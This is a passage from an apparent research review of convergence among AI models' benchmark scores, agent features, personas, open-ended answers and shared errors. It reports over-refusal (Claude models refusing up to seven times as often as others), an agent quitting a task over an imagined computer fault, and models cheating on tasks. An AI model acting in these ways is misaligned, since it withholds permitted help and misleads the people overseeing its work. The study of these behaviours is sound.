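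The formula shows how models of different capability can appear to tie when they score near a test's maximum. Two models at 145 and 150 on the Epoch scale should score 48% and 72% on ARC-AGI, as above. Two models at 165 and 170 are just as far apart in capability but should score 98.4% and 99.4%. Scores on several tests are already at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Any rival that is as good as GPT-6 Astra, or much better, will now appear to tie with it on these tests.

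The ceiling can also be well below 100%. If both models can easily do 75 of a test's 100 tasks and neither can do the other 25, both will score 75%, however much they differ on tasks of medium difficulty. This might explain part of the near-tie on AA-Robotics.

A tie at a test's ceiling shows that both models can do the tasks in the test, which is a real similarity and may be all some customers need. But it doesn't show how the models would do on harder work, and plenty of harder work remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

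### Level overall, with different strengths

A combined score can also hide differences that cancel out. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index and scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but Lee reports that it scored 164 on software engineering to Fable's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on a test of eleven professional fields but did badly at software engineering.

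Some of these specialities are at least a year old. Ho and colleagues compared models' scores with what the index predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests geographical reasoning from images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google for images. In Anthropic's November table, Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9% to Fable 5.2's 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra's 41.4%.

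Hendrycks expected competing models to keep their specialities, so this pattern does not count against his view. It fits less well with the idea that accurate models must all end up alike, at least when that idea is applied to capabilities, because developers have evidently found more than one way to reach the top of an index.

### Who introduced agent features, and who followed

Agent features are easier to date than capabilities, because developers announce them. Five have become common:

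- long step-by-step reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers;
- computer use, in which a model looks at images of a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard;
- support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data;
- coding agents that run in a programmer's command line, where they read and edit files and run programs;
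- instruction files, which are plain text files that tell an agent how to work on a particular project.

The table gives the month in which each of the three largest American developers first announced its version.

| Feature | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | OpenAI, September 2024 (o1-preview) | Google, December 2024 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | Anthropic, February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
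| Computer use | Anthropic, October 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | OpenAI, January 2025 (Operator) | Google, October 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) |
| MCP | Anthropic, November 2024 | OpenAI, March 2025 | Google, April 2025 |
| Command-line coding agent | Anthropic, February 2025 (Claude Code) | OpenAI, April 2025 (Codex CLI) | Google, June 2025 (Gemini CLI) |
| Instruction file | Anthropic, February 2025 (CLAUDE.md) | OpenAI, May 2025 (AGENTS.md) | Google, June 2025 (GEMINI.md) |

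All three companies had a version of four of the five features within six months. Google took a year to offer a computer-use model to outside developers, although it had shown a prototype, Project Mariner, in December 2024. "Skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent opens only when it needs them, also spread quickly. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025, and OpenAI supported them by December.

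This is convergence in the strict sense, since all three developers went from offering none of these features in August 2024 to offering all of them by late 2025. But a list that includes only features that spread will make any industry look uniform. Such a list leaves out OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, which launched in March 2023 and also connected a model to outside services. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, backed the plugin format, but Google and Anthropic did not adopt it, and OpenAI shut it down in April 2024.

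The first company in each row did not necessarily invent the feature either. Aider, an independent open-source program, was editing code from the command line in 2023, and the code editor Cursor supported instruction files before Claude Code existed. OpenAI announced Codex CLI seven weeks after Claude Code. That is quick for an imitation, but it would be unremarkable if both companies had been watching the same programmers use the same earlier tools. The dates alone can't establish which explanation is right. Copying is certain in one case, because Alibaba openly adapted its command-line agent, Qwen Code, from Google's published code for Gemini CLI.

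Companies can have the same feature and still differ in how well it works. On one version of OSWorld, a test of computer use, scores in Anthropic's November table ranged from 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra to 89.3% for Fable 5.2. Scores for coding agents were closer in September, when GPT-6 Astra in Codex, Fable 5 in Claude Code and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code scored about 67 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, and Fable 5.1 led with 70.

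### How the Model Context Protocol spread

Before MCP, a company that wanted its assistant to read a customer's files, messages and databases had to write a separate connector for each service, and so did each of its competitors. Connecting five assistants to 100 services would take 500 connectors. MCP is a shared protocol that each assistant and each service needs to implement only once, which reduces the total to 105 implementations.

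The service runs a program called an MCP server, which lists the actions it offers, such as searching a calendar, and the information each one needs. The assistant passes this list to the model. When the model outputs a request for an action, the assistant sends it to the server and returns the result to the model. These steps are the same whichever company trained the model.

Anthropic published MCP on November 25, 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. MCPowered's *Anthropic MCP* lists the launch partners as Block, Apollo, Zed and Replit, none of which develops leading models. On March 26, 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would support the protocol across its products, starting that day with its software kit for building agents. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar commitment for Gemini on April 9. By the end of the year there were more than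 10,000 public MCP servers, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*.

Rivals still had a reason to hesitate, because Anthropic controlled a standard their products increasingly relied on and could have changed it to suit Claude. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that looks after shared software. The founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) also lists AGENTS.md, from OpenAI, and goose, an agent from the payments company Block. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for a say in the new foundation's strategy, budget and choice of projects. The foundation later announced 97 new members.

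Economists call the mechanism a network effect. By adopting MCP in early 2025, OpenAI got the servers that people had already written for Claude, and it avoided having to persuade thousands of services to support a new protocol. Its decision also made every server more valuable, because a service that wrote one could now reach ChatGPT's users too. That gave more services a reason to write servers, which Claude could also use.

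OpenAI and Google added MCP to products they already sold; they were not replaced by developers that had it. In the simulated markets that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, by contrast, a trait became common because agents without it went bankrupt and copies of the survivors replaced them. The market may well have selected among protocols, since ChatGPT plugins were discontinued and MCP was not, but that is different from selecting among developers or their models.

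The adoption of MCP also differs from covert copying, because Anthropic published the protocol for rivals to use and gained when they did, whereas it objects when they distil Claude. Competition still had some influence, because an assistant that can't reach a customer's files is harder to sell. But a protocol becomes more useful to ChatGPT's customers when Claude uses it too, which isn't true of a friendly manner or a talent for mathematics. Network effects can therefore explain why rival products use exactly the same interface, but not why their models would write the same metaphor or make the same mistake.

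Instruction files have a weaker network effect than protocols. A project that uses three companies' agents is easier to maintain with one shared file, which is the argument for AGENTS.md. But a programmer can also keep three copies of the same text under different names, whereas two incompatible protocols need a translator between them. Anthropic and Google could therefore introduce their own file names with little inconvenience to their users, even as all three companies settled on one protocol.

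## Whether personas and open-ended answers have converged

Two models can solve the same problems and still be very different to talk to. Benchmarks can't measure this difference, because there is no correct way to greet a user or describe time. Researchers have compared models' personas and open-ended answers in other ways, and most of these comparisons show strong similarity between different developers' models at any one date. Whether the similarity is growing depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

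### A shared manner

Models' descriptions of their own personalities only weakly match people's impressions of them. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore made models choose between traits. The researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which it had picked. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and a second model judged which trait the answer showed. After thousands of choices between random pairs, the researchers gave each trait an Elo rating, the scoring system used in chess. A trait gains points when the model picks it, and gains more if the alternative has a high rating.

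Krishna and colleagues applied this method to nine models, each from a different developer, with 144 traits and 10,256 choices per model. They compared the models' rankings of the traits using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average across the 36 pairs of models was 0.763. The least similar pair, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and a small model called Trinity, had a correlation of 0.636, and the most similar, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, had a correlation of 0.906.

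Maiya and colleagues took three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, whose trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, and trained all three to have the same persona. The average rose to 0.87. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which come from competing companies, therefore ranked the traits about as similarly as models deliberately trained to have the same persona. The gap between 0.44 and 0.763 could reflect convergence over time, but it could also reflect model size, because the three models were much smaller than most of the nine.

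All nine models favoured a systematic, methodical and analytical manner, and all ranked "foolish" and "sycophantic" among their bottom 15 traits. They disagreed most about the traits in between. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models was typically about 22 places in the middle, compared with about 9 near the top and 16 near the bottom. "Poetic" varied most in the middle group, by about 37 places. Krishna and colleagues conclude that these middle-ranked traits are what give each model a distinct personality.

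Part of this pattern may come from using ranks. If the ratings of middling traits are close together, a small difference in rating moves a trait many places, whereas the same difference near the top moves it only a few. Models that disagreed equally about every trait would then seem to disagree most about the middling ones. But this would not explain why the models agree more about which traits to have than about which to avoid.

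The models also differed in how strongly they avoided creative traits such as "poetic" and "playful". An average trait has a rating of 1,000. Creative traits were rated fairly close to 1,000 in the models from Alibaba, Mistral and xAI, but averaged 757 in GPT-5.1. Under the usual Elo formula, a trait rated 757 would be chosen over an average trait about one time in five.

The method probably makes models look somewhat more alike than they are. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, judged every answer. If it tends to call any well-organised reply methodical, it will have raised "methodical" in all nine rankings. Everyday requests could have a similar effect, since a question about a spreadsheet suits a methodical answer better than a mystical one. The researchers also looked only at single replies, and to save money they mostly tested developers' smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude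 Opus 4.5. They expect larger models from the same developers to behave similarly but did not test this.

Krishna and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. Between the two, "structured" rose from 9th place to 1st and "patient" from 79th to 17th, while "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. This change fits users' complaints that GPT-4o's replacement was colder. Post-training is the most likely cause, because the two models probably share a base model. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.831, and by this measure GPT-5.1 was more like Claude Haiku 4.5 than like GPT-4o. That would be good evidence of convergence if GPT-4o had been less like the Claude models of its time, but the researchers compared GPT-4o only with GPT-5.1.

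### Different priorities

Methodical assistants can still differ over which aim matters more when two good aims conflict. Asked whether an internet company that serves rich cities and poor rural areas should charge the rural areas less, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised the need for profit.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write over 300,000 requests of this kind. They took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and paired them at random. For each pair, they generated a neutral request and versions written as if from users who already leaned toward one of the two values. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests.

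For each request, Claude Opus 4 described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers used this scale to score the twelve models' responses. They counted disagreement as high when the standard deviation of the scores was at least 1.5, which is the standard deviation if six models score 1 and the other six score 4. Disagreement was high on more than 70,000 requests, and at least two models differed significantly on over 220,000.

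Some values varied by company. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, OpenAI's to efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to emotional depth. Grok's position is unclear, because the paper groups it with OpenAI's models and the researchers' blog post groups it with Gemini. Other values, including social equity and business effectiveness, showed no clear pattern by company. Models from the same company also disagreed with each other. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 26,295 requests on which OpenAI's five models disagreed sharply and 20,790 on which Anthropic's five did.

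Refusals differed too. Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others, but they usually explained why and suggested an alternative. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse without explanation. However, Zhang and colleagues report in their blog post that every model refused more often when a request involved the grooming of children.

These figures don't measure how often models would disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately looked for requests that models would disagree on. They also took the values from Claude's conversations and mostly used Claude models as judges, which could exaggerate Claude's differences from other models. But their results are compatible with those of Krishna and colleagues, because two models can both be structured and analytical while one recommends the fair price and the other the profitable one.

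Long tasks may bring out further differences. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) describes the AI Village, an experiment in which models from several companies work together on weekly projects. During a chess tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that its computer was faulty, quit, and appointed itself the village's historian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed polite throughout, and DeepSeek's model sounded more robotic. Gemini 3 Pro later suspected similar faults but looked for ways around them. These are anecdotes, but a test that ends after one reply could not have revealed this behavior.

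Pillay also reports that when Moonshot released Kimi 2.5, several users who asked it who it was got the reply "I am Claude". Pillay attributes this to training on Claude's outputs. But a model can learn another model's name without learning the rest of its character.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Answers are easier to compare than personas, and one-word answers are the easiest of all. Parikh's census put each prompt to each model eight times. The full formula for its surprisal score, which is higher for answers that other models rarely give, is:

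surprisal = −log₂ [ (n + 1) / (N + V) ]

Here n is the number of times other models gave the same answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", naming 20 different trees, and 790 of the answers were "oak". A model that replies "oak" scores −log₂(791/852), or about 0.11 bits. A model that names a tree no other model named raises V to 21 and scores −log₂(1/853), or about 9.7 bits. Adding 1 to n keeps the score for such an answer finite.

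"Hammer" made up 95% of answers for tools, as "oak" did for trees, and "Sahara" made up 99% for deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of answers were the same. The most common answer had a median share of 58% across categories, and agreement was weakest on virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%. When the prompt asked only for a word, "serendipity" got 372 of 816 answers and the next most common, "apple", got 44.

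When Parikh removed the one-word limit, "oak" still led with 95%, so the limit didn't create these favourites. It did affect names, though. The models' favourite painter was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. When Parikh also asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, they said durian 44% of the time.

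Models also agreed more than people in categories other than trees. Parikh compared the models with American students surveyed in about 2004. In 18 of the 20 categories that matched, the models agreed on their top answer more than the students did. The top answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because each model answered eight times and each student once. But the gap was even wider, at 75% against 34%, when Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with full data.

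Although 92% of these votes went to answers that at least one student had also written, the models chose from a much narrower part of the human range. Oranges were the first fruit that 14% of students named, but only 3 of 828 model answers were oranges. Countries were an exception, as two-thirds of the students named the United States while the models divided their answers among Japan, France, Canada and others. The students were young Americans from one period, so a more varied group of people would probably have differed from the models even more.

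American and Chinese developers' models gave almost equally conventional answers. The 53 models from leading American developers averaged 1.54 bits and the 27 Chinese ones 1.59, so a typical Chinese model's answers were only about 3% less likely among the other models' answers. This is good evidence that the two groups favoured similar answers, because Chinese models were a minority of the 105 and would have scored noticeably higher if they had shared a separate set of favourites. However, all the prompts were in English, and the models might differ more in Chinese.

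Developers still leave some trace in their models' answers. Parikh compared the unusual answers that models shared and found that, for 56 of 93 models, the closest match came from the same family. Chance and general conventionality would have produced about 43. But none of the 5,460 pairs of models shared enough unusual answers to stand out.

### A mixed trend in the census

Parikh tested all the models in 2026, but they came out over five years, so their scores give some idea of how each developer's models have changed. A lower score means more conventional answers.

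| Models | First tested | In between | Last tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.06 | GPT-5, 1.47 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.24 |
| Google's Gemini Flash | 2.5, 1.63 | 3, 1.98 | 3.8, 1.20 |
| xAI's Grok | 4.20, 1.82 | 4.5, 1.17 | 4.7, 1.20 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 2.5 72B, 1.98 | 3 235B, 1.25 | 3.8 2.4T, 1.20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | 4.1, 1.32 | 4.5, 1.00; then 5, 1.67 | 5.5, 1.35 |
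| DeepSeek | V3-0324, 1.61 | V3.2, 3.23 | V4 Pro, 1.81 |

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional of all 105 models, but some of Anthropic's later models were less so, and DeepSeek's scores went up and down. Across all six developers, later models tended to be slightly more conventional (a rank correlation of −0.27 between release order and score, where a lower score means more conventional). When Parikh separated small models from large ones, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

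Models released by one developer at almost the same time can also differ. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19. When asked to name a cheese, Fable 5 said gouda every time, while most models said cheddar. This is a reason to be cautious about Krishna and colleagues' assumption that a developer's small model can stand in for its large one.

Some of the trend may come from step-by-step reasoning rather than favourites learned in training. Parikh could switch off this reasoning in 25 of the models. With it off, they averaged 2.10 bits instead of 1.54, and 22 of them became less conventional. Newer models often reason before they answer, so a change in the default setting could have made later releases look more conventional.

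### Longer answers

Patel and colleagues ran the broadest study of change over time. They gave their 68 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for original uses for everyday objects such as a shoe. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its overall meaning, and measured the distance between different developers' answers to the same prompt. For each of nine successive periods, they compared only models released around that time.

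On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the users' requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. To check whether a few models had caused the drop, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each developer. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

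The direction is therefore fairly secure, but the larger fall is harder to interpret. Patel and colleagues made one embedding from each complete list of uses for an object. If newer models write longer lists, two lists could share more of the obvious uses and their embeddings could be closer, even if the individual ideas were no more alike.

They also collected only one answer per model to each prompt, so they could not tell whether the models had become more like each other or each model had become more repetitive. Suppose two models each compare time to a river in half their answers and to a thief in the other half. Their answers will differ 50% of the time. If both later choose the river 90% of the time, their answers will differ only 18% of the time. The answers have become more similar because each model repeats itself more, but at both dates one model was as likely to choose the river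 as the other.

Qiu and colleagues could tell changes within a model from changes between models because they collected at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 prompts. They used 25 measures, ranging from sentence content to headers and lists. From 2024 to 2026, answers from the same open-weight model became clearly more alike on 17 measures and clearly less alike on five. Answers from different models became clearly less alike on 14 measures and clearly more alike on seven.

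Their embeddings, a broad measure of meaning, nonetheless showed the models moving closer together. The researchers agree with Patel and colleagues on this point but disagree with them about how much an embedding can show.

A single embedding of a whole answer mainly captures its subject and general theme. Suppose one model tells a poor sleeper to give up coffee and darken the bedroom, while another recommends a fixed bedtime and no screens. The embeddings will be close because both answers are friendly advice about sleep, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison would show few matches. When Qiu and colleagues compared answers this way, the distance between models grew by 9.6%. Models could therefore be moving towards the same themes while differing more in their specific points.

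The researchers also asked eight people to judge 90 pairs of answers. Their ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.606 with the sentence-by-sentence measure and 0.417 with the embedding. The embedding was almost unrelated to their ratings of similarity in form. It gave one pair a similarity of 0.852, but people rated that pair 2 out of 5 overall because the answers differed in content, length and layout.

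For 18 recent models, Qiu and colleagues also calculated how close different models were, relative to how much each one varied:

N = (distance between random answers − distance between models) / (distance between random answers − distance within one model)

N is 1 if two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as answers picked at random. For overall meaning, the distance was 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.101 between answers from the same model, so N was (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. This made the 18 models almost interchangeable by theme. N was only 0.115 for the way an answer opens, and the first words would often have been enough to identify the model.

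The human ratings are a good reason to prefer the finer measures for content, but Qiu and colleagues studied a much narrower range of models. The 15 they followed over time were mostly small, none came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the mix of sizes changed from year to year. Patel and colleagues covered far more developers, so their finding about broad themes is more likely to apply to the leading chatbots. Nobody has made the finer comparison over time for the leading chatbots.

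### The dispute over the "hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave the similarity between models its best-known name. The researchers had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical embeddings. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, reached 0.81, and both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a phone case. When the researchers plotted the models' metaphors for time, they saw two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

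Schaeffer and colleagues first object that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which is only about 0.11. But a paragraph about a new religion and one about oxygen have almost nothing in common, and any sensible writers, human or machine, would produce more similar texts if they answered the same question. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that this comparison only gives a sense of the scale.

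A better baseline is the similarity of two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.72 for such pairs when they grouped answers by their embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label the idea in each answer. The lowest of Jiang and colleagues' averages for different models are about this high, so they may reflect little more than a shared question and a similar chatbot style.

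Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of strong convergence. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold. An effect remains, because 61.2% of the original study's pairs passed it, about two to three times that share. But that figure comes from a test of how much individual models repeat themselves, so it is better evidence that each model is repetitive than that rival models are alike.

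In a more direct comparison of models, also from the original study, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models. They considered this high, because the answers would all have come from one model if the models were completely distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the answers would have come from about 22 models if they carried no trace of which model wrote them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and it is unclear how many different people the most similar answers would come from if 25 people had written the answers instead.

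Nobody has a good human comparison for these longer answers. The river is one of the oldest images of time, going back to Heraclitus, so models that use it constantly may be less varied than people, or may be reflecting human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the two groups of metaphors. When a language model labelled the metaphors in 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% contained a river and 3.3% involved weaving. This corrected description makes the answers look more uniform, and the researchers don't deny the concentration. But they do show that answers about time are more uniform than average. Across twelve subjects, including love, food and the internet, the most common idea made up an average of 39% of answers.

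Finally, they argue that the similarity is easier to reduce than Jiang and colleagues suggested. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and more answers could not be classified. Such instructions may have limited effect because models can agree on what counts as unusual, as Parikh's durians suggest.

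This critique weakens the case for similarity but does not overturn it. The census avoids the problem with embeddings because it counts only identical words, and it includes a human comparison in which people varied much more than models. It does not show how far the same is true of a story or a page of advice. The critique also weakens the evidence of a trend less. Patel and colleagues used the same prompts and embedding method for every period, so the similarity that comes from answering the same question should have been there from the start. That similarity can't explain why the distances fell, unless the length or style of the models' answers also changed.

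### What converged, what was already similar and what diverged

The clearest convergence is in the broad themes of open-ended answers, though it is modest for ordinary requests. Patel and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both found it, using different sets of models. Among the open-weight models, layout converged more. The distance between models fell by 40% in whether they used lists and by 22% in how they divided answers into paragraphs. People's ratings of form depended heavily on these features, so a reader could easily think chatbots were becoming more alike even while other differences grew.

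Some favourites were common well before 2026. The river appeared in 90.2% of the older answers about time, from 43 open-weight models, and in 80.5% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompts were slightly different and the developers differed too, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the river has become less common, but there is no sign that it only recently became dominant. Models from all three companies must have contributed to the 80.5%. Even if every answer from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had mentioned a river, more than a quarter of Google's would have had to as well.

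Models' preferences for particular one-word answers were partly established early and then grew stronger. In the categories where models agreed most, the oldest model from each of the six major developers averaged 1.04 bits, equivalent to an answer share of about 49%. The newest averaged 0.48 bits, or about 72%. Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models did not follow this trend steadily.

By early 2026, models from different developers widely shared a methodical assistant persona that avoids flattery, but there is too little earlier evidence to know whether they converged on it. GPT-4o already ranked "structured" 9th out of 144 traits, so the persona did not begin with GPT-5.1. The biggest change between those two models was that OpenAI chose to make GPT-5.1 less poetic, but this is evidence about only one developer.

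Openings, closings and vocabulary diverged among the open-weight models. The distance between their openings grew by 85%, and the difference in vocabulary variety grew by 78%. Most of these differences had little influence on people's ratings of similarity, but length, which diverged by 32%, did influence them. In 2025, Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models had different priorities when values conflicted, but nobody has repeated that test on later models, so those differences may have changed since.

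## Whether failure modes have converged

Models from different developers can share both mistakes, such as the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, and misconduct, such as cheating on a task. The evidence about mistakes covers hundreds of models, but most of those models are now old. The evidence about misconduct is more recent and shows the same kinds of misconduct in models from nearly every developer, but at very different rates.

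### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets. The first held 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. The second held 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and rated a quarter of the pairings themselves for comparison.

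On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong. This excludes the agreement between accurate models that comes from both being right.

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. On average, they picked the same one 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Every pair of models on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

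Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Two separately trained models seem unlikely to match so closely, so some of the models listed separately on a leaderboard may have similar origins.

This measure doesn't account for how many questions both models miss. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 four-option questions, with only four missed by both, the number expected by chance. If they pick the same wrong option on all four, their agreement is 100%, even though only one model was wrong on 32 of the 36 questions that at least one missed.

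The measure from Goel and colleagues takes this into account. It has the same form as error consistency but calculates observed and expected agreement differently. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If the models in the example are always fully confident, the observed agreement is 0.68 and the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. Their similarity is (0.68 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or only about 0.08.

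Using probabilities also helps when models are nearly evenly split between answers. If there are two options and one model gives option A a 51% chance while another gives it 49%, they choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost the same.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that similarities among one company's models could not inflate the result. In the more accurate groups, the models' mistakes were more alike.

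### What predicts a shared mistake

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models affects their agreement, holding the others constant. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies should agree on about 60% of their shared errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

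On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a common origin matters more than accuracy. Sharing a company adds about seven points and sharing a base architecture about eight, while an extra standard deviation of accuracy in both models adds five. This may be because many models on that leaderboard are modified versions of a few popular open-weight ones. The researchers did not have consistent information about architecture for Helm, where many of the models are proprietary, so some of the apparent effect of accuracy there could come from undisclosed connections between models.

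The shared-inputs view would predict the effects of company and architecture. The effect of accuracy across developers fits the view that the data and the task leave few good answers, since strong models should then be more alike than weak ones. Market selection explains the matching errors less well, because customers pay for accuracy but have no reason to prefer one wrong answer to another.

Post-training can change which mistakes a model makes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between models' accuracy and the similarity of their errors was stronger in models with post-training. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared the wrong answers of 37 models and found that those of the post-trained version of Llama 3 70B were unlike all the others. Its base model wasn't unusual, and neither was the post-trained version of its successor, Llama 3.1.

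Kim and colleagues, like Goel and colleagues, compared more accurate models with less accurate ones. Since models have become more accurate over time, the results suggest that their mistakes have converged, but neither group measured this directly by tracking the similarity of errors from year to year.

### Flawed questions and tempting answers

Two models can also agree on an answer because it is correct, even though the test marks it wrong. On MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, Bradley found 160 that all 37 models missed. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

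Bradley regards such questions as exceptional, but even a few could distort a comparison between strong and weak models. For example, a test might have 1,000 four-option questions, 30 of which have a wrong answer marked as correct. Suppose two unrelated models take it, guessing at random whenever they don't know the answer. If each knows half of the answers, they will choose the same answer on about 36% of the questions on which both are marked wrong, slightly more than the third expected by chance. If each knows 90%, the figure rises to about 81%, because they make few real mistakes and most of the questions on which both are marked wrong are ones both answered correctly. Accuracy would then appear to predict agreement on errors even if the models had nothing in common.

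Flawed questions can't account for the whole pattern. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that roughly one question in 15 was flawed in the older MMLU test. At that rate, there would be only about 800 flawed questions in Bradley's data, where the median pair of models shared about 4,600 errors. But the pair with the fewest shared errors had 994, so flawed questions could explain a large part of the agreement between the most accurate models. The claim of convergence depends on those models.

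Models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. People who write tests often include the result of a common slip, such as forgetting to convert minutes to hours, and two models that make the slip will choose the same option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and may appeal more to accurate models. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline. A better one would be how often two good students who both miss a question pick the same wrong answer.

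Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions were causing the trend and found that models were only slightly more similar on them. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain it, but wrong answer keys or tempting wrong options still could, since easy questions can have them too.

The wording of an option sometimes seems to be enough to make a model choose it. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages and with the options shuffled. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the question and asked the model to pick an answer from the list, it still strongly favoured certain answers, though not always the same ones. If other models favour similar wording, some shared errors may have little to do with the models' knowledge.

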